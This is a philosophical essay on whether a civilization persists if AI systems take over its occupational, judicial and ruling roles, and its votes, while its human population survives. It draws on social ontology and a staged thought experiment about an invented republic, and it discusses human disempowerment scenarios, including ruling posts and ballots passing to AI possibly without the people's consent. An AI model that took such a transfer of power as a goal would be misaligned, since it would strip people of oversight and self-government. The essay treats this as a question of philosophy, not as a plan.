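# Does a Civilization Persist When AI Takes Over Its Roles and Its People Remain?

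## When people remain and AI takes over their roles

A civilization is a large society together with its institutions and traditions, considered as one thing that lasts through time. Historians describe ancient Egypt as lasting some three thousand years, through many generations of Egyptians. Philosophers who study social groups ask what makes a civilization the same one from one century to the next. Many of their answers start from either the society's people or its arrangement of offices, jobs and duties. The two usually continue together, because people fill these roles and pass them on to other people.

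AI systems might do the work of a society's farmers, doctors, teachers and judges, and later hold their posts as well, while the people who used to do this work stay alive and well provided for. Would the civilization still exist, or would the same people now be part of something else?

Two papers on the risks of AI describe similar futures, but they are about how much control people keep. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy in which people keep their wealth while their part in economic decisions shrinks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers humans who remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over civilization's direction. Control is a separate question from persistence, because the subjects of an absolute monarch have little say in where their society is going, yet nobody infers that it has ceased to exist.

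Ordinary experience is of limited help here because societies replace their people slowly. In *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume pointed out that human generations do not replace one another all at once, as those of silkworms and butterflies do. People die and arrive one at a time, and the newcomers adapt to the constitution they find. Hume was arguing against the idea that government rests on each generation's consent, but his description also explains why few people doubt that a country is the same country after a hundred years. At every moment, nearly everyone in it was there the year before, and new arrivals learn their roles from those who already have them.

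Institutions go through the same turnover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* gives the example of the United States Supreme Court, which would still have been the Supreme Court if someone else had been a justice instead of Brett Kavanaugh.

In all these cases, when someone dies, retires or moves on, another person in the society takes their post. Every society also has people without posts, such as children and the retired, but they live among people who have posts, and most of them have held one or will. Ordinary turnover is therefore no precedent for a society in which AI holds every post.

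### Position and function

A judge who hears criminal and civil cases has a *role*, which is her place in the society's arrangement and consists of a position and a function. The *position* is her recognized standing, with its rights and duties. She may sentence an offender, the bailiff must carry out her orders, and she must hear both sides. The *function* is what the role contributes when someone performs it, in this case settling disputes.

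The sociologist Kingsley Davis made much the same distinction in *A Conceptual Analysis of Stratification* (1942). He defined a position as a place in a social structure, with rights and obligations toward the people in other positions, and a function as a contribution to the existence of a larger unit, such as a group or a society. He used "role" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean the way a particular person carries out a position.

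Suppose the judge decides a case, software drafts the opinion, and she corrects and signs it. Some of the work behind the function has moved to the software, but she still holds the position. The courts of England and Wales explicitly take this view in the UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Judicial Guidance*, which makes judges personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for artificial intelligence, said that the 2025 edition reinforces that responsibility (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025).

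Judges already use such tools, though mostly for smaller tasks. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses an AI tool to turn court filings into a timeline of the case. He told Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, that this would take his law clerks between half an hour and an hour. Rodriguez also co-wrote the best available survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which contacted a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) adds that 1.8%, or about two judges, used AI to draft orders, opinions or judgments for filing, and 1.8% used it to "make decisions".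 The true figures could be higher, since fewer than a quarter of the judges replied and some may not have wanted to admit using AI in these ways.

Position and function can separate further. The software might also read the evidence and propose the verdict, with the judge signing after thirty seconds. Disputes would still get settled, and only her signature would make the ruling binding, but it is less clear whether she would still be a judge in more than name. According to Davis, a person who falls completely short of a position's requirements does not occupy it at all. Yet he also held that official authority rests on the office rather than the person, so a governor who gained the office legitimately needs no special qualification. A judge who signs everything unread meets the formal requirement and perhaps none of the others. It would be clear that her position had passed to the software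 only if the law named the software as the judge.

The court where she sits is an *institution*, meaning a lasting set of roles governed by rules. Markets and schools are institutions too. She is also a *member* of her society, meaning that she belongs to it. People disagree about what makes someone belong, and possible answers are descent, residence, work and a sense of shared tradition.

On the traditional view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a society is more or less self-sufficient in people. It reproduces its own membership, has its own language and schooling, provides for itself economically and could in principle govern itself. An institution such as a court does none of this and recruits its judges from the society around it. One can therefore accept that a court could run without humans and still deny that a civilization could.

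The same entry describes an institution as a structure of roles with human persons in them. If having people in its roles is part of what makes something a court, then a bench of AI systems is not a court, however well it settles disputes. This would be an *occupancy condition*, a requirement built into a role about who or what may fill it. Another example is the requirement that the American president be at least 35.

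### Sameness, likeness and the end of a post

A civilization *persists* if the civilization at a later time is the same one that existed earlier, rather than one that is merely similar. Two district courts are separate courts even if they follow the same rules in identical buildings. A court can also move across town, rewrite its procedure and replace all its original judges while remaining the same court. People rely on this distinction whenever money is at stake. For example, a debt belongs to the country that borrowed, even if another country closely resembles it.

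If AI held a country's posts, the country might look very strange, with nobody leaving for work in the morning, or much as before, with the same trains running on the same timetable. To decide whether it is still the same civilization, we need a view about which changes a civilization can survive, as well as a list of what changed.

Whether a role is abolished or transferred also matters. Cities once employed lamplighters to light the streets. Electric lighting took over that function, and the post disappeared. This was the *abolition* of a role, and a lot of automation follows this pattern. In the *transfer* of a role, the post keeps its powers and duties but gets a new holder, as when the law appoints an AI system to a judge's seat.

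To see what difference it makes who holds a society's roles, we need a case in which every role survives and only the holders change. If the society abolished its roles one by one, someone could argue that the civilization had ended because its institutions had ended, regardless of who had held the roles. The table shows the combinations.

| | The society's people hold the roles | The roles have passed to AI |
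|---|---|---|
| **The same people are still there** | An ordinary year, in which a few people retire or change jobs | The people live on without their former posts |
| **Others have replaced them** | A century of turnover, after which descendants and newcomers hold the old posts | AI systems have replaced the people altogether, and the posts continue |

Hume's description covers the left-hand column. The upper right-hand cell is the puzzling one. The cell below it is useful mainly as a check, because it shows what we would have to accept if the roles alone were enough for a civilization to persist.

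### A republic of one million people

This invented example uses simple numbers and changes one thing at a time. A republic has one million people and 500,000 posts. Of these, 499,000 are producing posts on farms and in hospitals, schools and firms. The other 1,000 are ruling posts, whose holders make and apply the laws and run the government. The same million people live through all three stages, so no difference between the stages can come from a change of population. The posts keep their powers and duties throughout.

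| | Producing posts (499,000) | Ruling posts (1,000) | Votes | Humans alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1** | Humans hold them | Humans hold them | Humans cast them | 1,000,000 |
| **Stage 2** | AI holds them | Humans hold them | Humans cast them | 1,000,000 |
| **Stage 3** | AI holds them | AI holds them | AI casts them | 1,000,000 |
| **Reverse case** | AI holds them | AI holds them | AI casts them | 0 |

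At Stage 1 humans hold every post, but AI does 90% of the work. This is the case of the judge with the drafting software, extended to a whole country. If every post carried the same amount of work, the half a million people holding them would be left with enough work for 50,000 full-time posts.

At Stage 2, AI takes over the producing posts. An AI system is now the surgeon or the farm manager, in law as well as in practice. Humans still rule and vote, and could decide to take the posts back. Voting is a role too, with a position (the right to a ballot) and a function (choosing who governs).

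At Stage 3 AI also holds the ruling posts and casts the votes. The humans live well as relatives, patients and consumers, which are arguably roles too. Davis distinguished an office, a position in a deliberately created organization, from a status, a position that the whole society recognizes and nobody designed. Being someone's mother is a status, and no AI system has taken it over. So the humans at Stage 3 still have a few roles, though they have lost every post and every vote.

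The step from Stage 1 to Stage 2 moves 99.8% of the posts to AI. The step from Stage 2 to Stage 3 moves only the remaining 0.2%, but those posts carry the power to make and change the law. Someone who thinks a people's work holds a society together will look for a break at Stage 2, while someone who thinks self-government holds it together will look for one at Stage 3.

Real cases would fit these stages less neatly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises the possibility that people keep formal authority after losing effective influence. If a republic's ministers approved whatever their AI advisers put in front of them, like the judge who signs after thirty seconds, the republic could be formally at Stage 2 but close to Stage 3 in practice. The example assumes that the humans at Stage 2 really do decide. Stage 3 alone falls short of what the paper means by permanent disempowerment, which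 requires that people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. The example leaves open whether they have.

In the reverse case, the posts and laws are the same as in Stage 3, but no humans are left. AI systems plant the wheat, sit in the courts and hold elections on the usual date.

### Two ways of answering yes

On the two simplest views, the republic persists at Stage 3. According to the *role view*, a society persists as long as its system of roles continues, whoever fills them. All 500,000 posts still exist at Stage 3, and their holders are doing what the posts require. According to the *member view*, a society persists as long as its people do, whatever happens to their roles. All one million people are still there at Stage 3.

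Both views imply that the republic survives, but for different reasons. An AI system now presides over the judge's court, and she spends the day with her grandchildren. On the role view, the republic survives because the court still operates, and this would be true even if she had died. Defenders of the member view would instead cite the survival of the judge and everyone else in the republic, whether or not the court had closed. The views disagree about the reverse case, where the roles continue and the people do not, because only the role view implies that the republic survives. If the republic abolished all its posts and the people lived on, only the member view would imply that it survived.

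While members filled the roles, "society" could refer to both the people and the roles, and nobody had to choose between them. At Stage 3 the people and the roles remain, but the people no longer fill the roles, so the disagreement is over whether their doing so was part of what the civilization was. The *participation view* holds that it was. On this view, members are those who take part in a society's work or government, and people who lose every such role cease to be members. None of the republic's million human residents would then be members at Stage 3. On the *recognition view*, persistence depends on whether the members still recognize themselves in the society's tradition, and we can't tell from the description of Stage 3 whether they do.

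## The view that a society is its system of roles

The British anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown (1935), in *On the Concept of Function in Social Science*, modelled his account of society on the living body. A body constantly replaces its molecules and cells, but it remains the same body because its parts keep roughly the same arrangement. He defined a structure as a set of relations between units. The units are cells in a body and people in a society, where the relations include those of father and son, buyer and seller, and ruler and subject. Both kinds of structure can survive the replacement of some of their units.

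Radcliffe-Brown held that a society's structure lasts because its people keep dealing with one another, just as a body stays alive because its organs keep working. He distinguished a part's activity from its function, which is what the activity contributes to the whole. The stomach's activity is to secrete gastric fluid, and its function is to turn proteins into a form that the body can absorb. Punishing a crime is likewise an activity, and its function is whatever it contributes to maintaining the social structure. By this standard, a court whose judges never heard cases would contribute nothing, even if every seat were filled.

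In *On Social Structure* (1940), Radcliffe-Brown distinguished the actual relations between particular people at a given moment from their general pattern, which he called the structural form. An anthropologist who returns to a stable community after ten years will find that many people have died and children have taken their place. The actual relations have changed, but the structural form is nearly the same.

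Two different societies can have the same structure of roles, so the role view must also require that the existing network continue, with each new holder of a role taking over the previous holder's ongoing dealings. The republic meets this condition. When an AI system replaces the judge, it inherits her unfinished cases, and whoever had to carry out her orders now has to carry out the system's.

### Roles and communications as the units

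Radcliffe-Brown treats people as the units of a society and roles as the places they occupy. In *The Social System*, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons (1951) made the roles themselves the units for most large-scale analysis. He called a person's place in the system a "status" and what the person does there a "role", so his "status-role" is close to what "role" means here, a position together with a function. He compared the status-role to a particle in mechanics rather than to mass or velocity, because it is a unit of the social system and not generally a property of the person who holds it. On this view, a judge who is also a mother and a voter is a bundle of roles, and only her role as a judge is part of the court.

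Parsons and the sociologist Edward Shils likewise held that, for most purposes, the unit of a social system is the role, and that the individual is usually less important (Parsons and Shils, in *Social System*). In *The System of Modern Societies*, Parsons later treated people's personalities and bodies as part of the social system's environment. He also pointed out that a role never belongs to just one individual. A man is a father to his own children, but he fills a role that his society has for many men.

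Parsons described a society as a system of roles for the purpose of analysis, which doesn't imply that it could do without people. He warned that neither social systems nor personalities, as he used the terms, are concrete entities. His 1951 book also lists conditions that tie a social system closely to human beings. It must motivate enough of its participants to perform their roles, and it can't work in ways that are radically incompatible with what they need as organisms and personalities. He did not require it to meet everybody's needs, since a society may have to accept casualties in a war to survive. Unlike a smaller system such as a firm, a society must also be able to outlast a human lifetime from its own resources. Parsons therefore counted biological reproduction and the upbringing of children among its essential aspects.

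The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann went further than Parsons. He held that a society consists of communications, and that human beings, with their bodies and thoughts, belong to its environment. A communication combines information, an utterance and an understanding. When the judge announces a sentence of five years, her announcement is the utterance, and the information is that she chose five years from the range of possible sentences. The understanding occurs when the bailiff takes her words as an order. Her private opinion of the offender is not part of the communication unless she also communicates it.

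A judge takes only a moment to announce a prison sentence, but the announcement leads to an appeal, a prison record and a newspaper report. In *Who Qualifies for Communication?*, the sociologist Dirk Baecker applies Luhmann's theory to computers and says that a social system lasts only as long as further communications connect to earlier ones. The communications themselves never persist, so it is not odd that they are constantly replaced.

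Luhmann's theory goes further than the others in dropping the requirement that a society be made up of people. Replacing people with AI systems would change the kind of unit in Radcliffe-Brown's structure, but the units of Luhmann's society would still be communications, whoever or whatever prompted them. Jürgen Habermas, Luhmann's best-known critic, objected that systems theory neglects how a society looks to the people living in it, a concern closer to the recognition view.

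Even so, a society can depend on what is in its environment, as a fish depends on water. Luhmann held that communication relies on consciousness even though neither is part of the other. Baecker writes that a social system falters if there is no consciousness for it to address. A society without humans could therefore continue only if AI systems could do what human minds now do for communication.

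Luhmann thought that computers might eventually take part in communication. The obstacle he saw was that participants have to deal with ignorance as well as knowledge, because people often talk to find something out or to keep others from finding it out. Baecker adds that a participant must be independent, with its own memories and expectations and the freedom to turn away. It must also be able to distinguish itself from the exchange and be too complex for the others to understand fully. He suggests that communication is taking place when participants correct errors that others point out.

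Baecker wrote before today's chatbots and thought computers were probably not yet taking part. A chatbot that withdraws a false claim when a user objects provides some of the evidence he asked for. It is less clear whether a system built to answer every message has the independence he required.

### A court that replaces its judge

Philosophers who study the metaphysics of groups ask what kind of thing a court or a committee is. One simple answer, that a group is just its members, implies that a court becomes a different court whenever a judge retires, and that two committees with the same members are a single committee.

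Structural accounts avoid both results. Paul Sheehy argues that a group is a real thing composed of individuals who stand in certain relations. Katherine Ritchie represents the structure of an organized group as a set of *nodes*, or positions, connected by relations. The group comes into existence when people occupy the nodes and stand in those relations. In her 2013 version, it persists as long as the occupants still stand in the functional relations the structure requires.

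The philosopher Kit Fine (2020), in *The Identity of Social Groups*, explains in more detail how a group can change its members. He argues that groups are the same general sort of thing as material objects, and he describes both with two operations. The first, *rigid embodiment*, combines particular objects into a whole through a relation between them. His example is the couple that John and Mary form by being married.

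Suppose that in a small court Ana is the judge, Ben is the clerk and Carla is the bailiff. Let *R* be the relation that holds when one person decides cases, another records the decisions and a third carries them out. On this account, Ana, Ben and Carla in the relation *R* form a rigid embodiment, written ⟨Ana, Ben, Carla; *R*⟩. If Ana and Ben exchanged jobs, the same three people would form a different rigid embodiment, ⟨Ben, Ana, Carla; *R*⟩. Similarly, two committees with the same members can be distinct because the members stand in different relations in each.

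On Friday Ana retires, and on Monday Dev takes her seat. The result is ⟨Dev, Ben, Carla; *R*⟩, a new rigid embodiment because it has a new component. If the court had been identical to the first whole, it would have ended when Ana left. Fine therefore needs the second operation, *variable embodiment*, which produces an object that can appear as different rigid embodiments at different times. A principle determines which one it appears as at each time. For the court, the principle might pick out whoever lawfully holds the three posts. The full court would also include its building, since Fine counts buildings, places and cultural artifacts as part of the material of groups.

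| Time | Holder of the judge's seat | Rigid embodiment | Variable embodiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Friday morning** | Ana | ⟨Ana, Ben, Carla; *R*⟩ | The court |
| **The weekend** | Nobody | Ben and Carla, with the judge's node empty | The same court |
| **Monday** | Dev | ⟨Dev, Ben, Carla; *R*⟩ | The same court |
| **Years later** | An AI system | ⟨AI system, Ben, Carla; *R*⟩ | The same court, if its principle admits an AI judge |

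Fine's theory can handle the weekend because it allows a node to be empty, as when a family has one parent. The last row is harder. His diagram of a traditional family attaches the property of being male to the father's node. A diagram of a court could likewise attach the property of being human to the judge's node, which would be an occupancy condition. Fine also holds that any constraints on how a variable embodiment can appear are essential to it. If one such constraint is that judges must be human, no court survives the appointment of an AI judge, but if the only constraint is lawful appointment, the court continues. We can use his theory to place the requirement, but we need another argument to decide whether there is one.

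The answer would also affect what the republic can do. According to Fine, a country declares war when its leader does, because of the leader's position in its structure. If an AI system can hold that position at Stage 3, its declaration puts the republic at war. Otherwise, the republic has no leader and has not declared war.

### From Stage 1 to the reverse case

On the pure role view, each step is only a change of staff, so the republic persists at every stage, and also in the reverse case. The theories behind the view don't all go this far. The table extends each theory to the republic, although none of the theorists discussed a case like it.

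| Version | Stages 1 to 3 | Reverse case |
|---|---|---|
| **Radcliffe-Brown, with human units only** | Persists, though relations among the humans change greatly | Ends |
| **Radcliffe-Brown, extended to AI units** | Persists | Persists |
| **Parsons** | Probably persists | Ends as a society, because nobody has children |
| **Luhmann** | Persists, because people are still there to address | Persists if AI systems can take part in communication |
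| **Ritchie (2013 version)** | Persists if AI systems can occupy the nodes | Persists on the same condition |
| **Fine** | Depends on the republic's principle | Depends on the republic's principle |

At Stage 1 humans hold every post and the relations are still between people, but AI does 90% of the work. This is a difficulty for Radcliffe-Brown's account, because he held that the activities of human beings and their groups are what maintain a social structure. A defender can reply that the activity continues and its source doesn't matter, but this is already a small departure from what he wrote.

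The departure matters more by Stage 3, when AI systems hold the posts. If only humans can be units, those systems are outside the structure, which then consists of a million people connected by kinship, friendship and whatever else they still do together. The republic would then persist because a society can survive a great change in its structure, and the continuation of its posts would be irrelevant. Anyone who says that the republic persists because its posts do has to count AI systems among the units.

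Radcliffe-Brown also distinguished the *individual*, a human being as a biological organism, from the *person*, the whole set of that human being's social relationships. The retired judge is the same individual at Stage 3. As a person, she has lost her relationships with the bailiff, the lawyers and the candidates she used to vote for, but kept those with her children and neighbours. The role view can therefore allow that the republic persists even though almost everyone in it has lost part of who they were as a person.

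Parsons is harder to apply. He treated withdrawal from posts as a threat to social systems because other people then have to do without the benefits they expected. At Stage 3 people withdraw on an enormous scale, but nobody does without those benefits, because AI does the work. People still have children and raise them, so the republic also meets his condition about reproduction. But that condition was meant to keep a society supplied with new participants, and no child at Stage 3 will grow up to hold a post. The republic meets his definition as worded, but whether it fulfils the definition's purpose depends on how much weight we give to the roles people still have, such as parent and neighbour.

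Ritchie's account would have to be loosened to cover a republic. Fine reports that Ritchie's organized groups require members to join voluntarily and share some intentions. Committees meet these conditions, but most people are citizens of a country because of where or to whom they were born. The conditions would also require the AI systems at Stage 3 to have joined the republic willingly and to share its aims, not just to do the work well.

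### Whether AI systems can be the units

Radcliffe-Brown called individual human beings "the essential units in this instance". The phrase "in this instance" may leave room for other units elsewhere, but in a 1950 passage included in the selection *Radcliffe-Brown on Function and Structure*, he wrote without qualification that "the components of social structures are human beings". Citing him in support of a civilization run by AI would require an additional premise, that an AI system can be a unit of a social structure.

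Some of his other remarks make the premise easier to defend. In *On Social Structure* he described the relations among a queen bee, the workers and the drones, and those between a cat and her kittens, as social phenomena. A relation could therefore be social without involving humans, although all his examples involve organisms. In the selection he also defined a social relation as an adjustment of interests between organisms, where an interest is any behaviour that we regard as purposive. He added that a society's rules exist when its members either state them or follow them.

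An AI judge that pursues goals, adjusts to what others want and follows the rules of procedure fits this description except for the word "organism". A defender of the role view can argue that the word makes no difference, because a unit contributes its activity and its relations to other units to a structure, and an AI system can supply both. Bodies offer a partial precedent, since a patient with an artificial heart valve is still the same living patient. But the reverse case is closer to replacing every cell with a machine part, and it is much less obvious that an organism would survive that.

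Radcliffe-Brown agreed that a society's practices work only through their effects on the thoughts, sentiments and actions of individuals, which counts against the extension. This causes no difficulty at Stage 3, because a sentence from an AI judge can still frighten the offender and reassure the neighbours, so punishment can do what it did before. In the reverse case, practices can affect only AI systems, and people disagree about whether such systems have thoughts or sentiments. If they only act, trials might continue without doing anything they used to do for the society. Radcliffe-Brown warned that the same practice can have different functions in different settings, as clerical celibacy did in the early Christian Church and in the Roman Catholic Church of his own day.

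More recently, Hanschmann argued in his dissertation, *The Metaphysics of Organized Social Groups*, that groups with no members cannot exist because they could not interact with the material world. If only humans can be members, the courts and farms of the reverse case have no members, so on his view they would not exist as organized groups. But AI systems that plant wheat and enforce sentences do interact with the world, so his argument gives no reason to deny that they could be members.

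The objection about human units is therefore strongest against the role view's verdict on the reverse case. At Stage 3 there are still people for the institutions to affect, even if AI systems run those institutions.

### What has to stay the same

Radcliffe-Brown thought his comparison of societies with organisms had a limit, because a society can change its structural type "without any breach of continuity", whereas a pig does not turn into a hippopotamus. He also thought that societies rarely die, and that a society in disorder usually struggles toward some new order instead. One exception he mentioned was an Australian tribe overwhelmed by white settlement. In *On Social Structure* he added that even the most revolutionary changes leave some continuity of structure, but he didn't say how much a society needs to persist.

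If a society can replace its people and also change its structure, it is unclear what it must keep to remain the same society. How serious this problem is depends on where one society ends and another begins, a question Radcliffe-Brown thought sociologists had never really faced. He asked whether the British Empire was one society or several, and whether a Chinese village was a society or only part of one. The invented republic avoids this difficulty only because its description specifies its people and posts.

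Ritchie's account faced the same problem. Her 2013 version required a group's structure to remain in place, but by 2020 she allowed groups to persist through changes in it. Fine had already argued that groups can survive such changes, citing companies that reorganize and countries that change their system of government after a revolution. He also imagined a society called the Inconstants, whose policy is to change their structure radically every year. This society could not persist if its structure stayed the same. Hanschmann describes a group that replaces its members, changes the relations in which they must stand and eventually ceases to exist. He argues that three leading accounts of organized groups can't accommodate this case.

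Variable embodiment can describe all these cases, because the principle behind a group need not require a fixed structure. But we could choose among several principles for a country. If the principle follows the lawful succession of its offices, the republic persists even in the reverse case. If it follows the residents and their descendants, the republic lasts through Stage 3 and ends when the last human dies. A third principle would follow the members' shared thought that this is *our* nation, which Fine says holds a group together as much as anything does. The theory of embodiment gives no reason to prefer any of these, so a defender of the role view has to argue for the first.

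The defender has a good reply to the objection about structural change. The roles in the republic stay the same, so we don't need to know how much change in its roles a society can survive. The defender needs to claim only that keeping the same roles is *enough* for a society to persist. Countries that survive revolutions show only that keeping the same roles is not always necessary.

This reply creates a problem. If a country abolishes its monarchy and rebuilds its courts but remains the same country, something other than those roles must explain why it persisted, and the obvious candidate is its people. Suppose, then, that continuing roles and continuing people are each enough for persistence. The million people of the republic might all move to an island and set up new institutions there, leaving AI systems to run the old posts at home. Both societies would then be the original republic,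 which is impossible, because they are two societies and the republic was one. Anyone who holds the role view has to say that the people on the island have left their civilization behind, even if they all believe they brought it with them.

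## The view that a society is its people

On the member view, the million people who move to the island take their society with them, and the AI systems at home keep running its old institutions. The best-known political argument for separating a people from its institutions comes from the English philosopher John Locke, who wanted to show that a people can outlive its government.

### Locke on the end of a government

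The last chapter of Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), *Of the Dissolution of Government*, begins by distinguishing the end of a society from the end of its government. People form a society when each agrees with all the rest to act as one body. They then authorize a legislature to make their laws. A society usually ends through foreign conquest, which scatters its people and leaves each to look for safety in another society. A government can't outlast its society, just as the frame of a house can't stand once a whirlwind has scattered its materials.

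Locke argued that a society can outlast its government. If a king puts his own will in place of the laws, or stops the legislature from meeting, the people no longer owe obedience and may set up a new legislature, with different members, a different form, or both. The right of resistance Locke was defending depends on the society surviving, because if a people ceased to exist along with its legislature, nobody would be left with the right to set up a new one.

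Two of Locke's examples resemble Stage 3, where AI holds the ruling posts and casts the votes. Locke held that a prince who changes the electors without the people's consent, and against their interest, has changed the legislature, because the legislators those electors choose are not the people's choice. He also held that delivering the people into the power of foreigners dissolves the government, even if the legislature itself does it. So if the ballots and ruling posts passed to AI without the people's consent, the republic's government would dissolve at Stage 3, but its society would still exist and could set up a new one. If the people chose AI rule, the society would also survive, because it would only have changed its form of government.

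A society may be unable to use its right to form a new government. Locke thought it a mockery to tell people that they may act like free men once they are in chains, so he concluded that they may act earlier, to prevent tyranny. He also judged governments by the powers they actually exercise, and he held that a legislature needs freedom to debate and time to finish its work. By that standard, a republic whose ministers only rubber-stamped AI advice might already have lost its government at Stage 2.

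Locke defends the member view only in part, however. He called the legislature the soul that gives a commonwealth its "form, life, and unity", and wrote that when it is broken, "dissolution and death follows". He also said that when nobody enforces the laws, the people become a confused multitude. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his claim that the society survives to elect a new legislature. Perhaps he meant that the agreement to act as one body outlives the legislature, but not indefinitely, since he also says that a society can preserve itself only through a settled legislature. The people at Stage 3 are at least not a confused multitude, because the AI courts still enforce the laws.

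### What a group is made of

The closest support for the member view in metaphysics is Katherine Hawley's *Social Mereology* (mereology is the theory of parts and wholes). She argues that a committee or a team is a material object with people among its parts. One of her reasons is that the same group has both physical and social features. A book group fits into a kitchen and makes enough noise to wake the baby, and it also brings prestige in the village. This is easy to explain if the group is an object made up of its readers.

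A common objection is that if a judge is part of a court, the judge's arm must be part of it too. Hawley accepts this, and suggests that the nine-member United States Supreme Court has eighteen arms among its parts. The arms are not members, because being a member takes more than being a part. Physiologists, not metaphysicians, explain what makes some of a dog's parts organs, and similarly, a group's own rules explain what makes some of its parts members.

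Hawley argues that a group composed of its members can survive when one of them leaves. An animal, similarly, survives the replacement of its cells even though they are parts of it. Still, her account gives the member view only part of what it needs, because it explains what a society consists of but not how much of it can change before another society takes its place.

### A court written as a set

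The philosopher Nikk Effingham identifies groups with sets. An ordinary set can't change its members, so the set {Ana, Ben, Carla} could not be a court that replaces its judge. Effingham therefore uses a set of ordered pairs, each consisting of an instant and the set of individuals who belong to the group at that instant (Lasagni 2022, *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*).

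Take the small court again. At *t*₁ its members are Ana, Ben and Carla. By *t*₂ Dev has replaced Ana as judge, and by *t*₃ Ella has replaced Carla as bailiff. If we consider only these three times, the court is the set

*G* = { ⟨*t*₁, {Ana, Ben, Carla}⟩, ⟨*t*₂, {Dev, Ben, Carla}⟩, ⟨*t*₃, {Dev, Ben, Ella}⟩ }

Someone is a member of *G* at a time if *G* contains an ordered pair of that time and a set that includes that person. Ana is therefore a member at *t*₁ but not at *t*₂, and by *t*₃ only Ben remains from the original court. *G* itself has the same three pairs throughout, just as a timetable can list different trains for Monday and Tuesday without changing.

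The notation leaves out who does what. Unlike Fine's rigid embodiment, *G* would be the same if Ana and Ben had exchanged jobs at *t*₁, because the order of names inside a set makes no difference. Now let *P* be the set of the republic's million people. Its history is

{ ⟨Stage 1, *P*⟩, ⟨Stage 2, *P*⟩, ⟨Stage 3, *P*⟩ }

Half a million posts get new holders between Stage 1 and Stage 3, but the second term in each pair stays the same, which represents the member view in symbols.

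It doesn't support the member view, because we could write down other sets just as easily. One pairs each stage with whoever holds the posts, which means humans at Stage 1 and AI systems at Stage 3. Another pairs *t*₁ with Ana, Ben and Carla, and *t*₂ with three bakers in Lyon. All these sets exist if any do, and set theory doesn't settle which of them the word "republic" refers to. Hawley makes a similar point about universities. One object consists of a university's people, a larger one consists of the people and the buildings, and the university's name could refer to either.

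### Groups that last only a moment

Isaac Wilhelm proposed in *The Stage Theory of Groups* (2020) that a group is a whole made up of momentary stages, each consisting of some individuals at one time. In Wilhelm's later *Pluralities, Counterparts, and Groups*, the group is only the individuals at a single time. On this later view, two groups are identical only if they have the same members at the same time, so Tuesday's court is never identical to Monday's, even if nobody has joined or left.

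The Supreme Court once had Antonin Scalia as a member. According to Wilhelm, this is true because an earlier group that included Scalia is a *counterpart* of the present court. A group's counterpart at another time is a group at least as similar to it as any other group existing then. Which kind of similarity counts depends on the speaker's context.

Strictly speaking, no civilization persists on this theory, with or without AI. We can still ask whether it would be true to say at Stage 3, "This republic used to have human judges." That depends on whether the group we are talking about has a counterpart at Stage 1 that had human judges. The obvious counterpart of the million people at Stage 3 is the same million people at Stage 1. If we were talking about the AI officeholders, their counterpart might be the human officials who held the posts before them.

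The reverse case shows a gap in the definition. If a counterpart only has to be the most similar group available, some group will always qualify, because Wilhelm counts almost any collection as a group, including the pigeons under a bridge. The republic could then never end while anything was left. He presumably intends a minimum degree of similarity, since he writes elsewhere of groups that are "sufficiently similar". A defender of the member view would set that minimum so that a later group must include the earlier people or their successors, which Wilhelm's theory allows but does not require.

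### Whether the answer varies with context

August Faller, whose theory also uses stages and counterparts, argues that whether we count a group as the same depends on context, and that a theory of momentary stages explains this best. Faller also draws on the fact that groups split. When a congregation divides in two, it is implausible that two congregations had been sitting in the same pews all along. A stage theorist can say that there was one congregation before the split, with two counterparts afterwards.

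The same approach can apply to the island. The people who left and the AI-run state at home may both be counterparts of the old republic. Neither is strictly identical to it, so this doesn't imply that one republic is two. "The republic moved to the island" could be true in a conversation about families and traditions, and "the republic stayed where it was" in one about treaties.

Some of the disagreement over Stage 3 could well be of this kind. A bank that holds the republic's bonds and the retired judge could both be right. The bank will call it the same republic as long as the treasury pays, while the judge might say it is no longer the country she served, because she is thinking of who makes the decisions.

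I doubt that this explains the whole disagreement. Two people could agree that they are asking whether the million still belong to the society they belonged to at Stage 1. One could say yes because everyone is still there, while the other says no because nobody takes part any more. They share a context but disagree about what matters in it. Faller's argument shows that the word "same" allows both answers, but they still have to argue about which one to give.

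Some practical decisions also require a single answer. An international body with one seat for the republic can't give it to both the island and the state at home. Jansen (2007), in *The Diachronic Identity of Social Entities*, argues that the identity of states and associations over time is a practical question, which a group can partly settle by its own decision, within external limits. A club formed by a merger, for instance, might decide which of the two older clubs' histories to count as its own. After the split, though, the islanders and the AI government would each claim to be the group entitled to decide.

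### From Stage 1 to the reverse case, counting people

In the simplest form of the member view, a society persists as long as its people are there. Locke's version also requires that they still form one body. The table applies both versions to the republic, assuming for now that AI systems are not members.

| Case | Simple member view | Locke's version |
|---|---|---|
| **Stages 1 and 2** | Persists | Society and government both persist |
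| **Stage 3** | Persists | Society persists; the government dissolves unless the people chose the change |
| **The people move to the island together** | Persists on the island | Persists on the island |
| **The people scatter across the world** | Persists | Ends |
| **Reverse case** | Ends with the last human | Ends with the last human |

The two versions of this view differ only when the people scatter, and in that case Locke's is more plausible. If a million people join a hundred other countries and never meet again, they have survived, but it is odd to say that their society has survived too.

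Jansen gives a separate reason to think the republic ends in the reverse case. Laws, borders and universities exist because several minds together accept the rules that create them. A world without sentient rational beings would still have earthquakes and electrons, but it would not have Poland. If AI systems have no minds, the reverse case contains no republic, only machines behaving as if there were one. But the argument applies to minds of any kind, so it would not support the member view if AI systems could accept rules in the relevant sense.

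Suppose that fifty years after the republic's last member dies, the AI systems raise children from stored embryos. Has the republic come back? *What are social groups?* (Epstein, 2017) considers a group defined by a property that ten people have in spring, nobody in summer and eleven in autumn. The property alone doesn't determine whether this is one group or two, because some kinds of group can survive a gap and others can't. If a society lasts only while its people do, the children would found a new one, even though they descend from the old one's members and may grow up under its laws.

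### People without a civilization

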